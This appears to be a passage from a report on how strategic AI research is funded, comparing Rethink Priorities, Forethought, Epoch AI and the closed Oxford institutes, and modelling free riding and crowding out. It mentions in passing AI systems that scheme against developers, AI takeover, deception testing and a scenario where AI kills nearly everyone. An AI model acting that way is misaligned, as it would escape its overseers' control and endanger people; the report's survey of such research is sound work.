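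Halving a project's value often won't change the decision to work on it. The best project on a distant question can easily be more than twice as good as the best one on an early question, particularly for a researcher who knows the distant subject well. The commenter therefore thought the prospect of AI help should be a factor in choosing a topic but shouldn't rule one out.

The commenter also doubted that many questions had more than a 90 per cent chance of being overtaken. Outside researchers may lack access to the best AI systems, people need time to absorb new ideas, and AI may get good at engineering well before it gets good at philosophy. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, in which AI agents handled the engineering but not the research, slightly supports this last worry. But it covered only two papers and used mid-2026 systems, so it is weak evidence about what AI will do in 2030.

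One of the proposal's authors thought that probabilities above 90 per cent were sometimes reasonable. Someone living before the industrial revolution could have predicted that people would become much better able to think about space strategy before anyone went to the moon. The author also disliked treating the chance of help as a simple discount. If work done now matters only in worlds where help doesn't come, researchers should plan for those worlds in particular, and the author wasn't sure whether they would have more or less influence there than in others.

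Some preparations take so long that the analysis has to come early, even when the danger is distant. Suppose AI will be able to do good strategic research in five years, a biological danger will arrive in eight, and the best defence takes four years to build. Somebody has to decide on the defence by the end of year four, before AI can help. Another commenter on the proposal mentioned biological monitoring and coalition building as work with similar delays. The political-will essay likewise predicts that AI will speed up research much more than agreement among people. If governments needed two years to accept an answer from AI, it would be of little use a month before a treaty had to be signed.

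### When analysis doesn't settle the argument

Good studies may also fail to change decisions because their readers disagree about something the studies don't resolve. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), who work with RAND, an American non-profit research institution, tried to help with this in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* by turning polarised debates into work on concrete strategies. They argue that humanity needs two things to benefit from AI: a way for people and AI to coexist in which people keep meaningful control over their lives, and a global security system stable enough to let them build it.

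Yuan (2026), introducing a Chinese translation of the paper for a research centre at Fudan University, describes one camp that insists on rapid AI progress and another that sees AI as an existential threat. The Chinese editors were most impressed by the idea that the United States and China share an interest in avoiding a future in which they can no longer determine their own course.

The translation appeared three weeks after the original, so at least one piece of strategic analysis quickly found readers in a rival country. But it offers fairly little common ground. Two governments can both want to keep control of their future while each believes it must build AGI first to do so. Learning that they share this interest would be useful to them only if it led one of them to choose differently, and they can't determine whether to slow down from such a general aim.

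More specific disagreements may be easier to study. Second Thoughts' *What Are the Real Questions in AI?* argues that disputes over AI policy often come from unstated factual assumptions. Opponents of regulation tend to think AI won't be a very big deal, while supporters of safety measures think it could soon have an enormous impact. If that is the real disagreement, evidence about AI's effects could change some minds.

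This doesn't explain every case. The political-will essay discusses Dean Ball, who takes superintelligence fairly seriously but thinks early regulation could lock in bad rules and doesn't trust the US government to regulate well. Its author thinks the main difference is that Ball considers catastrophe much less likely. That is also a disagreement about facts, but another report probably won't resolve it because it concerns an event that has never happened.

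Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* brought together one group of authors who think AI could transform the world very quickly and another who expect gradual improvement of the kind that followed electricity or the internet. They still disagree substantially, but both groups broadly accept that AI will remain a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. That narrows the disagreement enough that a funder deciding on a programme that produces results before then may not need to know which group is right, though a funder preparing for what comes after still does.

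RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* also aims to get past disputes over definitions and give analysts a common starting point. RAND could use its crisis exercises to test whether this helps. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants discuss an imagined AI crisis with a simulated National Security Advisor. Researchers could give half the groups a strategic study beforehand and compare their recommendations with those of the other half. If the recommendations were the same, that would be fairly good evidence that the study wouldn't matter in a real crisis, though participants might behave differently when the stakes were real.

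Some studies may never reach the people who make decisions. The political-will essay argues that most policymakers won't read a 50-page paper and are more likely to take a problem seriously if they hear about it repeatedly from independent sources. A second report that reaches the same conclusion could then be useful even if it adds nothing to what researchers know. The essay therefore urges funders to stop treating repetition as a reason to refuse grants for AI governance. But having several trusted people present one good report would often be cheaper than paying for several reports.

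Publishing a study can also matter when every reader already knows its findings. A RAND model of the race to AGI suggests that countries will keep having reasons to speed up until they have ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks. Common knowledge means that each side knows the risks, knows that the other side knows them, and so on. RAND acknowledges that the model omits much of the real race's complexity.

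Suppose two governments each get 10 if both slow down and 4 if both race. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and the other gets 7. Both do better if they slow down together, but each should slow down only if it thinks the other is more than 57 per cent likely to do the same. Each may have privately concluded that racing is dangerous and still put that likelihood at 50 per cent. A joint study that both publicly endorse could raise each government's estimate to 60 per cent and lead both to slow down, even if neither learns anything new about AI. Giving each government the same study in secret would not have this effect. The joint study would not help if racing alone were worth 12, because each government would then do better by racing whatever the other did.

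## What independent research teams have achieved

If no single user will pay for an analysis, donors can pay an outside team to do it for everyone. A third-party research team works for other organisations and is not an AI developer, a government or the field's main funder. Several such teams have tried to supply strategic analysis of AI. Five questions help to judge them:

- Does the team get going, with enough money and staff to do more than plan?
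- Does it last?
- Does it publish its work, or deliver it only to clients?
- Does anyone act differently because of it?
- Can it reach conclusions that the people who pay for it would dislike?

A team can do well on some of these and badly on others. For example, a consultancy might change its clients' decisions every month but publish nothing. A famous scenario might reach a million readers without affecting what any of them decide to do.

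### Rethink Priorities' two strategy teams

Rethink Priorities, which commissioned Dickens's review of neglected work, has twice tried to build an AI strategy team. Marcus Davis and Peter Wildeford founded the charity in 2018 to compare ways of doing good. It also works on animal welfare, global health, public opinion and the possible consciousness of AI systems.

Rethink Priorities' original AI team was called AI Governance and Strategy. By mid-2023 it was working on computing power, China, the conduct of AI companies and US regulation. It concentrated on quick answers for decisions that governments and companies would soon have to make, and it received more requests than its staff could meet. The team became the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank focused on Washington policy. Rethink Priorities and IAPS both expected to achieve more apart, partly because they needed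 different operational support, and they planned to complete the separation in 2026. When Davis became sole chief executive, Rethink Priorities announced that Wildeford would concentrate on AI projects and remain chief advisory executive of IAPS.

IAPS established itself and found demand for its work. But while officials are waiting to learn how well US export controls on chips are working, they usually aren't waiting for an answer to a question such as which AI danger comes first. None of the team's four subjects in 2023 was as general as that second question. When asked why it wanted another AI team, Rethink Priorities replied that plenty of useful AI work lay outside Washington policy.

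Rethink Priorities' new AI Strategy team had $15,000 in hand on 30 September 2025 and expected to spend about $25,000 that year, according to *2026 Funding Opportunities* (2025). The organization asked donors for $525,000 to run a full team through 2026, or $270,000 for a smaller start.

Wildeford (2023) estimates in *AMA*, a public question-and-answer session, that one more researcher costs the organisation about $174,000 a year. Half of that is salary, and the rest covers taxes and benefits, operations and management. At that rate, the new team had enough money for about a month of one person's time. The smaller funding request would have paid for a year and a half, and the larger one for three years.

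Rethink Priorities invited interest from analysts on 20 November 2025, in *kierangreig's Quick takes* (2025), then looked for someone to lead them. Its advertisement, *AI Strategy Team Lead*, had a deadline of 8 February 2026 and offered a salary of $120,000 to $200,000. With the other costs in Wildeford's breakdown, the lead alone would cost $207,000 to $287,000, which is most or all of the smaller request. The lead would have to raise money and look after clients while setting the research agenda, managing analysts and helping new projects start.

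80,000 Hours noted in a guide dated 16 April 2026 that the team had not yet published anything, and the guide still contained that note in July. The lack of publications meant little in April, two months after the application deadline, but it means more now because the team still doesn't seem to have published anything as of early October. The team may have lacked money or a suitable lead, or it may have been writing for clients. Rethink Priorities did publish Dickens's review, but Dickens states in it that the views are his own and not the organisation's.

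Rethink Priorities has done better at helping other groups get started. Its Special Projects programme gives young organisations a legal home and handles their hiring and payroll. It supported nine of them in 2025. The programme supported Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, in their early days. It covers its costs from fees, and only groups that pay get its services, so free riding isn't a problem.

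### Client work and shared questions

Rethink Priorities can't easily move money to a new strategy team because most of its funding is tied to specific projects or causes. Its main institutional funders typically give no unrestricted money. Donor preferences also limit how it uses the unrestricted money it does have. For example, it expected to spend about $915,000 on invertebrate welfare by the end of 2026 but planned to use no unrestricted money for this, partly because of the preferences of several key donors.

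Departments differed a good deal in how long their restricted money would last at the 2025 rate of spending:

| Department | In hand, 30 September 2025 | Estimated 2025 spending | Months covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global health and development | $1,265,000 | $1,035,000 | 14.7 |
| Animal welfare | $1,405,000 | $1,595,000 | 10.6 |
| Surveys and data analysis | $220,000 | $355,000 | 7.4 |
| Worldview investigations | $445,000 | $825,000 | 6.5 |

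Rethink Priorities aims for at least 12 months of funding in every area. Only global health, which worked mainly as a consultancy in 2025, had that much. Worldview investigations, which compares whole causes, had the least. This order is consistent with clients paying for answers to their own questions and leaving shared questions to others. But the figures cover one organisation on one day, when many grant requests were pending, and a single large grant could have changed the order.

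In 2025 the global health department spent only 5 to 10 per cent of its time on independent research. It completed 12 commissioned projects that year, for clients that included the Gates Foundation, the Packard Foundation and The Nature Conservancy. The commissions covered their own costs, but demand for them left little room for other work, even though the department hired three more researchers.

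If the department divided its budget in proportion to its time, it spent between $52,000 and $104,000 on independent research. Such projects typically last four weeks and cost $30,000 to $60,000 each, so this would pay for roughly one to three a year. The department wants to raise the share to 20 per cent in 2026, which would pay for about three to seven.

This can happen even when researchers don't prefer their clients' questions. Suppose a department can spend $40,000 of staff time on either a commission worth $50,000 to one client or a study worth $10,000 to each of ten foundations. The study would be worth twice as much in total, but only the client will cover the salaries, so a department with no unrestricted money has to take the commission.

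Unrestricted gifts would allow the global health department to choose the study. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, offered to match such gifts dollar for dollar, up to $400,000, through 2027. In late 2025 the department had raised about $100,000 in qualifying gifts and had pledges for another $150,000. Donors had not used up the offer, but it still had two years to run.

Wildeford acknowledged that Rethink Priorities, like nearly any organisation, has to "follow the money." He saw some good in this, because donors' wishes independently check the organisation's judgement. But he thought it unlikely that donors' priorities were the best things to work on, and worried that they would steer the organisation more than he wanted.

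Client funding also affects who sees the results. Wildeford guessed that Rethink Priorities produced more than 100 pieces of work in 2022, and said it had published less than half of them. Some were confidential from the start. It meant to publish others but lacked the time or money, because its clients didn't prioritize publication or pay for it. A questioner had counted 32 published pieces. Core spending that year was about $6.8 million, which is less than $68,000 per piece by Wildeford's guess, but about $212,000 per published piece. Where clients agree, paying to publish existing reports may therefore be one of the cheapest ways to increase the supply of shared analysis.

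Paid work can be useful to more people than those who fund it. After the US government paused foreign aid in January 2025, the global health team raised money for a guide to help donors respond, which the Associated Press covered. The team also worked with one philanthropist to design a comparison of climate and global health programmes, a question that interests many others. Applying these global health cases to AI strategy is an extrapolation, but a lead who has to look after clients would presumably feel the same pull towards client work.

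### Forethought, Epoch and the smaller teams

Forethought started up much faster than Rethink Priorities' second strategy team. It grew out of shared documents and seminars, started work in mid-2024 and used an older foundation to set up its operations. When it introduced itself in March 2025, Forethought had about a year of funding from two wealthy donors and was looking for another $1 million to $2 million.

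Forethought published more than 20 research papers in its first year. Its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) sets out a baseline budget of $4.1 million for 2026, enough for about 13 full-time staff, and an expanded budget of $5.1 million for 16. Both plans average about $318,000 per person, including programmes and overheads. Forethought had enough money to run the baseline plan until mid-December 2026. It asked for $2.4 million to continue that plan until June 2027, or $3.9 million to expand and operate until the same date.

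The people involved probably explain much of the difference. One of Forethought's founders, William MacAskill, was already a well-known philosopher, and the group said it would hire from the handful of people with the best records on hard questions about AI's future. When donors consider funding a study that hasn't been written, they can still judge the people who will write it. Rethink Priorities was asking donors to back a team before it had found someone to lead it. If this is right, established researchers will raise money more easily than new ones, even when the new ones have a better question.

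The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has concentrated on a few large projects. After its *AI 2027* scenario, it published an updated forecasting model and, in July 2026, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which proposes that the United States and China cooperate on a temporary pause in frontier AI research.

Epoch AI mostly supplies evidence that others can use in their strategic analysis. For example, it tracks the computing power behind AI models and tests what the models can do. The sceptic who replied to the 2019 essay on strategy research wanted this sort of data. Some of Epoch's income comes from clients, and its *We’re a team of scientists investigating the future of AI* advertises custom research and advice alongside the free material.

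AI Impacts, which Katja Grace co-founded, is best known for its surveys of machine-learning researchers. Its 2023 survey drew 2,778 responses. A commenter in the discussion with Wildeford listed AI Impacts among four groups that could have made more good hires that year with more money. Convergence Analysis, which published the 2019 essay, later turned to scenarios and AI regulation. In 2024 it published a review of AI rules in the United States, the European Union and China.

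80,000 Hours' list of possible employers for macrostrategy researchers includes neither of these groups, but this isn't evidence that they have closed. The list also leaves out Epoch, which was still publishing scores for new AI models in September 2026.

### Why two Oxford institutes closed

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and it closed on 16 April 2024. The institute attributed its closure to its troubled relationship with the university's Faculty of Philosophy. The faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

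A shortage of donors therefore doesn't explain the closure. The institute was not allowed to raise money or hire, and a larger gift would not have lifted that freeze. A home outside the university might have saved it. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began inside the institute and left in 2021. GovAI (2026) reports that its research team grew from 11 people to 17 during 2025. This comparison is only suggestive, because GovAI studies policy and so more people want its research.

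The Global Priorities Institute, also at Oxford, studied how to compare the world's problems. It published a research agenda in 2024 and has since closed. There doesn't seem to be an equally clear public account of why. Sharing a university isn't enough to show that it closed for the same reason, and without an account of its finances, the closure can't be attributed to free riding either.

A third group, Open Philanthropy's Worldview Investigations team, was part of a funder. Forethought's *Donate* page lists it with the two institutes among organisations that worked on big questions about AI and the future and no longer exist. In late 2025, Rethink Priorities described itself as one of the last organisations to compare causes across the board.

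Some of the expertise survived. Toby Ord, formerly of the Future of Humanity Institute, was due to work with Forethought on the governance of space, and Tom Davidson moved from Open Philanthropy to the UK's AI Security Institute and then to Forethought. But researchers who find new jobs don't necessarily continue their old projects, and building a new institution around them takes time.

### Attention and changed decisions

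A study has changed a decision if someone acted differently because of it. Views, citations and praise don't show this. Good evidence would include which person or organisation made the decision, what they had been planning, and some reason to think the study caused the change.

*AI 2027* has had about as much attention as strategic analysis can get. Published in April 2025, it describes, month by month, how companies might automate AI research within a few years. In one ending, AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other, a slowdown prevents this. According to Semafor's opinion column *View*, the scenario was widely discussed in technology and politics around the world. US Vice President JD Vance told an interviewer in May 2025 that he had read it. Asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause as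 well.

A very senior official said in an interview that he had read *AI 2027*, and he also raised the usual objection to the kind of slowdown that its better ending requires. No government, company or funder seems to have publicly given the scenario as its reason for a particular decision. It may still have had an effect, since a scenario can lead thousands of readers to change jobs or raise the subject with a politician without leaving much trace. The number of members of Congress who publicly discussed AGI or loss of control grew quickly over roughly the same period, but AI was also improving and in the news, which could explain the growth.

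Kokotajlo told Semafor that the aim of *AI 2040* was careful analysis rather than persuasion, and that he hoped more politically skilled people would turn it into a compelling plan. That division of labour is sensible if such people exist, but without them even excellent analysis could change nothing.

Forethought's claims of influence are more specific. According to its Donate page, 80,000 Hours told Forethought that its work was one of the main influences on a new ranking of world problems, which placed extreme concentration of power second. Forethought had published a report on AI-enabled coups, in which a small group uses AI to seize control of a country. This is the best example because Forethought names both the organisation and the decision, and a careers adviser's ranking can affect which jobs people apply for. The close ties between the two organisations weaken the example, since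 MacAskill also co-founded 80,000 Hours.

Other claims are harder to assess:

- The page credits Forethought's research with the creation of the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund, a venture capital firm set up by Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator. Elsewhere, it says only that the research "helped to catalyze" a fund. On that weaker version, Ralston might have started it anyway.
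- It says the research has fed into AI companies' plans, but it names no company and no plan. In late 2025 Forethought still listed persuading companies to build in safeguards as work for 2026.
- It reports that people have viewed the research more than 100,000 times. This is attention, and it may include many views by the same few readers.

Forethought also argues that this style of research has a strong track record, because early writing by Bostrom, Carl Shulman, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano prompted much of today's work on AI risk. That writing clearly mattered, but a list of successes doesn't show how likely a new team is to succeed, since most of the research that led nowhere has been forgotten. In a fundraising post, Forethought's leader called the organisation a good bet with high variance and said it was unclear how to make even a rough estimate of its value.

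To be worth its baseline budget of $4.1 million, Forethought's research must move $41 million a year to uses that are 10 per cent better, or $8.2 million a year to uses that are 50 per cent better. The larger amount is about 2 per cent of what the AI safety funders on Manifund's list expect to give in 2026. A team that can change which problems a whole field takes seriously could conceivably move either amount, but Forethought has not published evidence that it has done so.

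Rethink Priorities has also struggled to measure its influence on decisions. It has said that its biggest early mistake was not planning how each project would influence decision-makers, and that it relied too much on publishing research and hoping it would have an effect. In 2023 Wildeford said the organization was trying to list the decisions it had contributed to and estimate its influence on each. In late 2025 it was still developing an evaluation system and expected to present results in 2026.

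Wildeford gave some reasons for the delay. A funder gets advice from several sources, and sometimes good advice stops a grant or confirms that an idea is unpromising. The team's work on invertebrates took three years to lead to new grants, so a count after two years would have included none of them.

Influence on clients is easier to trace. Family Empowerment Media, a charity that asked Rethink Priorities to review its analysis of a possible new programme, says the review directly affected its decision. A client knows what it asked and what it had intended to do. A team that publishes all its AI research for free will find it harder to prove that it is useful, because it doesn't know most of its readers. Donors who insist on proof could unintentionally push the team towards private commissions.

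Strategic research can change decisions and still be wrong, so influence alone doesn't show that it succeeded. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book *The Population Bomb*. The book predicted imminent famine, a fear that proved wildly exaggerated, but it helped persuade several governments to act. Many Indian states required people to be sterilised before they could get water, ration cards or medical care, and China introduced its one-child policy.

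### Independence from those who pay

Funders can influence which questions a team takes on, what answers it gives and what it can publish. At Rethink Priorities, the clearest effect is on the questions. Its global health team finished 23 commissioned reports between 2021 and mid-2023, 78 per cent of them for Open Philanthropy. Rethink Priorities warned that relying on a few donors limited what it could work on, and that its impact could be severely limited if one of them changed its mind. Clients also edit and approve many of the global health team's reports before publication. These edits may only remove confidential details, but readers can't tell whether they remove anything else.

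Forethought relies on donors more than on clients. It encourages senior researchers to follow their own instincts about what matters and to publish freely, and says it has no party line. This protects researchers from pressure from their managers but leaves the organisation exposed to pressure from its donors. It started with only two donors, so losing either could have cost it a large part of its budget. Forethought gave the need to diversify its funding as one reason for seeking more money.

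The best-known dispute is about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch released in November 2024 for testing AI models. OpenAI had paid for the work, but Epoch didn't disclose this until 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored highly on the test. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying. Critics also pointed out that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, which could have given it an unfair advantage.

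Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had made a mistake in not being more open. He said Epoch's contract had prevented disclosure until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors earlier. On the risk of cheating, he said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, and that Epoch was keeping a separate set that OpenAI could not see.

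The reply concedes the main complaint, and a verbal agreement is weak protection for a test that many people rely on. But later events give some reason to think that OpenAI's money didn't determine Epoch's results. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and published a score of about 10 per cent, far below the roughly 25 per cent OpenAI had announced. The results weren't strictly comparable, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested and Epoch used a newer set of problems, but Epoch still published a figure that embarrassed its funder.

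OpenAI had a commercial reason to fund a hard mathematics test, which also gave everyone else a useful measure of progress. It would have had much less reason to pay for a study of whether it should slow down, and a team that depended on its contracts might never propose one. Readers couldn't tell from Epoch's published work whether this had happened.

Close personal ties also make agreement among these teams less informative than it looks. Davidson works at Forethought, sits on Epoch AI's board and used to work at Open Philanthropy, whose successor has endorsed Forethought to other donors. Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, advises Epoch and recommends Forethought on its donation page. None of this is improper, and such ties are hard to avoid in a field with perhaps a few dozen specialists.

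In the earlier example, the majority vote of three studies was right 78 per cent of the time only because their errors were independent. Suppose instead that half the time all three teams follow a shared assumption, which is right 70 per cent of the time, like each study alone. The majority is then right 74 per cent of the time, and the second and third studies together add 0.42 units of value instead of 0.84. A foundation that wants an independent second opinion on Forethought's conclusions might do better to pay a team whose members have never worked with Forethought's team, even if they start out knowing less about AI.

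## Whether funders make up the shortfall

The free-rider argument assumes that no single user of strategic analysis gains enough to pay for the right amount of it. But one large member of a group may pay alone while the smaller members benefit for free, which Mancur Olson called an exploitation of the great by the small. Coefficient Giving is the obvious candidate for that large member here, since it accounts for more than half of the AI safety giving that Manifund has listed.

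### One member with a large stake

In the original example, ten organisations each valued G dollars' worth of analysis at 200,000 × ln G, and together they spent a tenth of the best total. Suppose one of them is instead a large foundation that values it at 1.5 million × ln G. The foundation spends until G reaches 1.5 million dollars, where another dollar of analysis is worth one dollar to it (1,500,000/G = 1). At that point, another dollar of analysis is worth about 13 cents to each of the other nine, so they spend nothing.

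The best total is 3.3 million dollars, because the large stake and the nine small ones all count towards it. The group therefore gets 45 per cent of the best amount instead of 10 per cent. The premise is still true, since the foundation doesn't pay for the full amount, but the group would gain much less from closing the gap. Going from 1.5 million to 3.3 million dollars would bring a net gain of about 800,000 dollars, compared with 2.8 million in the original example.

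This assumes the foundation publishes the analysis it pays for. If it kept the analysis to itself, the other nine would spend $200,000 of their own and miss out on about $3.6 million in benefits. Persuading a large funder to publish can therefore be worth more than four times as much as persuading it to spend the right amount.

A funder with a large enough budget can also justify paying for a study alone. In an earlier example, a study cost $300,000 and had a 5 per cent chance of making a foundation's grants 10 per cent more effective. It wasn't worth buying for a foundation with $20 million to give, but a foundation would break even if the answer affected $60 million of its grants. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in August 2026, so it would break even on such a study if the answer affected about a sixth of that month's grants.

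Some questions, such as how a campaign group should divide its staff's time, matter little to a grantmaker's own choices. A funder with a large budget still has no reason to pay for those answers unless it cares whether the campaign succeeds. Coefficient Giving apparently does care about such results. It wrote in a 2026 recruitment post that if funding could prevent a global catastrophe from AI or biotechnology and doesn't, "we consider it our responsibility". A foundation that really counted everyone's benefit would spend the whole $3.3 million in the example, and the premise would then be false.

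### What an outside grant adds

In the original example, ten organisations together spend 200,000 dollars on analysis when they should spend 2 million. A donor's grant of 100,000 would produce no extra analysis. The organisations add money only until the total reaches 200,000, so they would cut their own spending to 100,000. If each gave 20,000 dollars before the grant, each would now give 10,000 and spend the rest on something else.

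A grant of 200,000 dollars replaces everything the organisations were spending, an effect economists call crowding out. Only the dollars beyond that add to the supply. To reach the best total, the donor would have to pay the full 2 million dollars, not just the missing 1.8 million.

The economist Peter Warr proved a related result in 1983. If 5,000 dollars moves from one contributor to another, the first gives 5,000 less to the public good, the second gives 5,000 more, and the total stays the same. Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian showed in 1986 that this holds as long as nobody loses more money than they were giving before the transfer. A bigger transfer can change the total, because the person who loses the money can't cut their contribution below zero.

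The same limit explains why an outside grant often does add to the total amount of research. If the ten organisations were spending nothing on a question, they have nothing to cut, so every dollar of the grant buys new research. Crowding out is also incomplete if organisations buy more analysis when they have more money, or if their staff value having done the work themselves. The organisations may also not know about the grant until they have done the work.

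In the example with the large foundation, the nine small organisations spend nothing, so only the foundation can cut back. If another donor gives 300,000 dollars, the foundation can reduce its own spending to 1.2 million. A new donor who wants more strategic analysis should therefore look for studies that the foundation has decided not to fund, or doesn't know about.

Grantmakers also argue about crowding out in practice, usually as a question of counterfactual impact. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* (Campos and Schiff) describes a long-running dispute over a $30 million grant to OpenAI from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Critics think the grant helped to speed up AI progress. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have given Open Philanthropy some influence over OpenAI's approach to safety. Defenders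 are in effect claiming almost complete crowding out, which neither side can verify.

### Analysis inside the largest funder

Coefficient Giving has done a good deal of strategic analysis itself. In 2019 it began to build a Worldview Investigations team to examine the beliefs behind its choice of causes, especially its beliefs about AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, recalls an early summary of the hypotheses it was testing: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." The team published long reports on each:

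- **Soon:** Ajeya Cotra forecast the arrival of transformative AI by comparing the computing power it might need with biological benchmarks. Carlsmith estimated how much computation a human brain does.
- **Fast:** Tom Davidson modelled how quickly AI would go on improving, based mainly on growth in computing power.
- **Big:** Davidson studied whether AI could cause explosive economic growth, and David Roodman modelled the long-run path of world output.
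- **Bad:** Carlsmith wrote about AI systems that seek power or scheme against their developers, and Cotra about how AI might take over.

Carlsmith also credits the team with work on AI-enabled coups, the subject of the Forethought report that seems to have influenced 80,000 Hours.

The team wanted its reasoning to be clear enough that a thoughtful reader who didn't trust its staff could follow it and either be persuaded or point out the mistake. Its model was GiveWell's public write-ups on the cost-effectiveness of malaria nets. According to Carlsmith, the team knew that most of its potential audience would never read so closely. It published anyway, partly because the possibility of being checked was good for its own thinking. A funder can therefore have a selfish reason to give analysis away, since readers may find errors in it.

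Open Philanthropy also ran a contest that paid outsiders for the best challenges to its views on AI. Jason Schukraft, who answered questions about the results, said the winning entries hadn't moved the judges' views a great deal. He added that the staff disagreed among themselves and that different judges might have picked different winners. The small change in the judges' views is hard to interpret, because it could mean either that their views were sound or that they were stubborn.

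Luke Muehlhauser, who led the funder's grants on AI governance, explained in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020) why the funder needed this kind of work. He found it hard to say which intermediate goals would improve the long-run outcome. Stricter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the danger, or it might shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might make politics less of a fight over fixed resources, or it might leave too little time to prepare.

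In Muehlhauser's example, a $1 million grant has a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise has no effect, so it produces 40 units on average, or one per $25,000. If the grant also has a 20 per cent chance of doing 100 units of harm, the average falls to 20 units, or one per $50,000. A funder that requires at least one unit per $30,000 would then reject it, even though it is twice as likely to help as to harm. Muehlhauser therefore favoured research into which goals were worth pursuing, alongside training people and supporting the few goals that already looked good.

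He also gave an encouraging example of a foundation-funded study. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on nuclear proliferation. Ash Carter and his co-authors presented its report to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, and Nunn later said it had an "astounding effect" on him and other senators. The law that followed provided hundreds of millions of dollars to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, and by 2013 the programme had disposed of more than 7,600 warheads. This is better evidence of influence than any of the AI teams can offer, because the decision-maker himself cited the report. But Carter recalled that the two senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme.

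In late 2022 Rethink Priorities tried to help with the problem Muehlhauser had described, which it called "limited strategic clarity". It sent its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* to 229 people it thought knew the field, and 107 replied. Respondents gave their overall plans for surviving the arrival of transformative AI and their opinions on funding for 53 possible goals. Such a survey costs little and collects judgements that people already hold, but it can't settle a question that all of them find confusing.

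The team has since closed, and Carlsmith and Cotra have taken their skills to other employers. Carlsmith left for Anthropic in November 2025. Cotra now works on threat models and loss-of-control risks at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, according to her staff page, *Ajeya Cotra*.

By June 2026 Coefficient Giving was hiring again. It listed some decisions it had to make over the next few years, such as which sub-fields to back and how fast to spend, in an advertisement for research posts on global catastrophic risks, *Research Fellow / Research Officer / Senior Researcher / Research Director (GCR)*. It admitted that many of the underlying questions were ones "we don't currently have the time or the specialized depth to answer well". Its new team for projects that matter most if transformative AI comes soon also does macrostrategy research to work out what the right grant programmes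 are.

The advertised pay was $319,500 to $416,000 a year. The top salary is 0.04 per cent of $1 billion, so a researcher would justify it by making $1 billion of grants 0.04 per cent more useful. Coefficient Giving therefore has no reason to wait for somebody else to pay, but it has trouble finding people. It says it has sometimes hired fewer people than it wanted and is unwilling to lower its standards.

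The premise that no user gains enough to pay for the research looks mostly false for questions about how to divide AI safety grants, yet the largest user still lacks good answers. Free riding can't explain that shortage. More money might even make it harder for outside teams to hire. The lowest salary in the funder's job advertisement is about 60 per cent above the highest that Rethink Priorities offered for the head of its AI strategy team. If the funder hires someone who would otherwise have worked for an independent team, and uses the research only to advise its own managers, other organisations could end up with less analysis.

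### What its grants pay for

In its call for proposals on AI governance, Coefficient Giving defined strategic analysis as work on how AI could cause a catastrophe, when powerful AI might arrive and how fast it might then improve. It asked applicants to consider whether any plausible result of their research would have concrete implications for strategy or policy. Since the call closed, Coefficient Giving has moved staff from it to finding important gaps themselves, and it hasn't decided when to hold another.

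Its grants show how differently it pays for different kinds of work:

| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, after June 2022 | AI "worldview investigations" | $188,558 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Data, testing of AI models and new work on the economics of AI | $68 million over three years |
| Redwood Research, 2026 | Mainly technical research on controlling AI | More than $70 million over two years |
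| Resolution, 2026 | Alignment research by a new organisation | $160 million |
| Jacob Tsimerman's institute, 2026 | Encouraging leading mathematicians to work on AI safety | $10 million to start |

The smallest figure comes from Longterm Wiki's *Epoch — AI Worldview Investigations*, a copy of the funder's grant record, and the others come from Coefficient Giving's 2026 update. The update gives only selected examples, so the table can't show what share of the money goes to strategic analysis. According to MATS's fellowship listing, *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, the technical safety team's grants totaled over $150 million in 2025, but there is no comparable total for strategy.

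Epoch's renewal is the most relevant of the large grants. It averages almost $23 million a year, more than twice the roughly $10 million needed to employ 50 strategy researchers at $200,000 each. But it mostly pays for evidence, which others still have to use to compare dangers. The grant therefore helps more if strategists mainly lack data, as the sceptic in the 2019 discussion thinks, than if the main need is for someone to rank the plans.

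### Money with conditions

Coefficient Giving prefers to start with small grants for specific work. Under the governance call, a first grant would usually be $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. Coefficient Giving set a higher bar for unrestricted funding than for project funding because a whole organisation is harder to assess. It advised organisations whose plans differed much from their past successes to apply for project grants, and generally discouraged proposals for new organisations with several broad aims.

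These rules are reasonable for a funder that doesn't know its applicants well. They fit strategic analysis rather badly, because part of the work is finding out which question to ask. For example, a grant might fund a year's work on a question worth 1 unit, with a one-in-three chance that the team soon discovers a related question worth 2. The year is worth 1.33 units on average if the team can switch, and 1 if it can't. But if a team that was free to switch instead had a one-in-three chance of drifting to a question worth nothing, the year would be worth only 0.67 on average. The best policy therefore depends on how much the funder trusts the team to choose questions.

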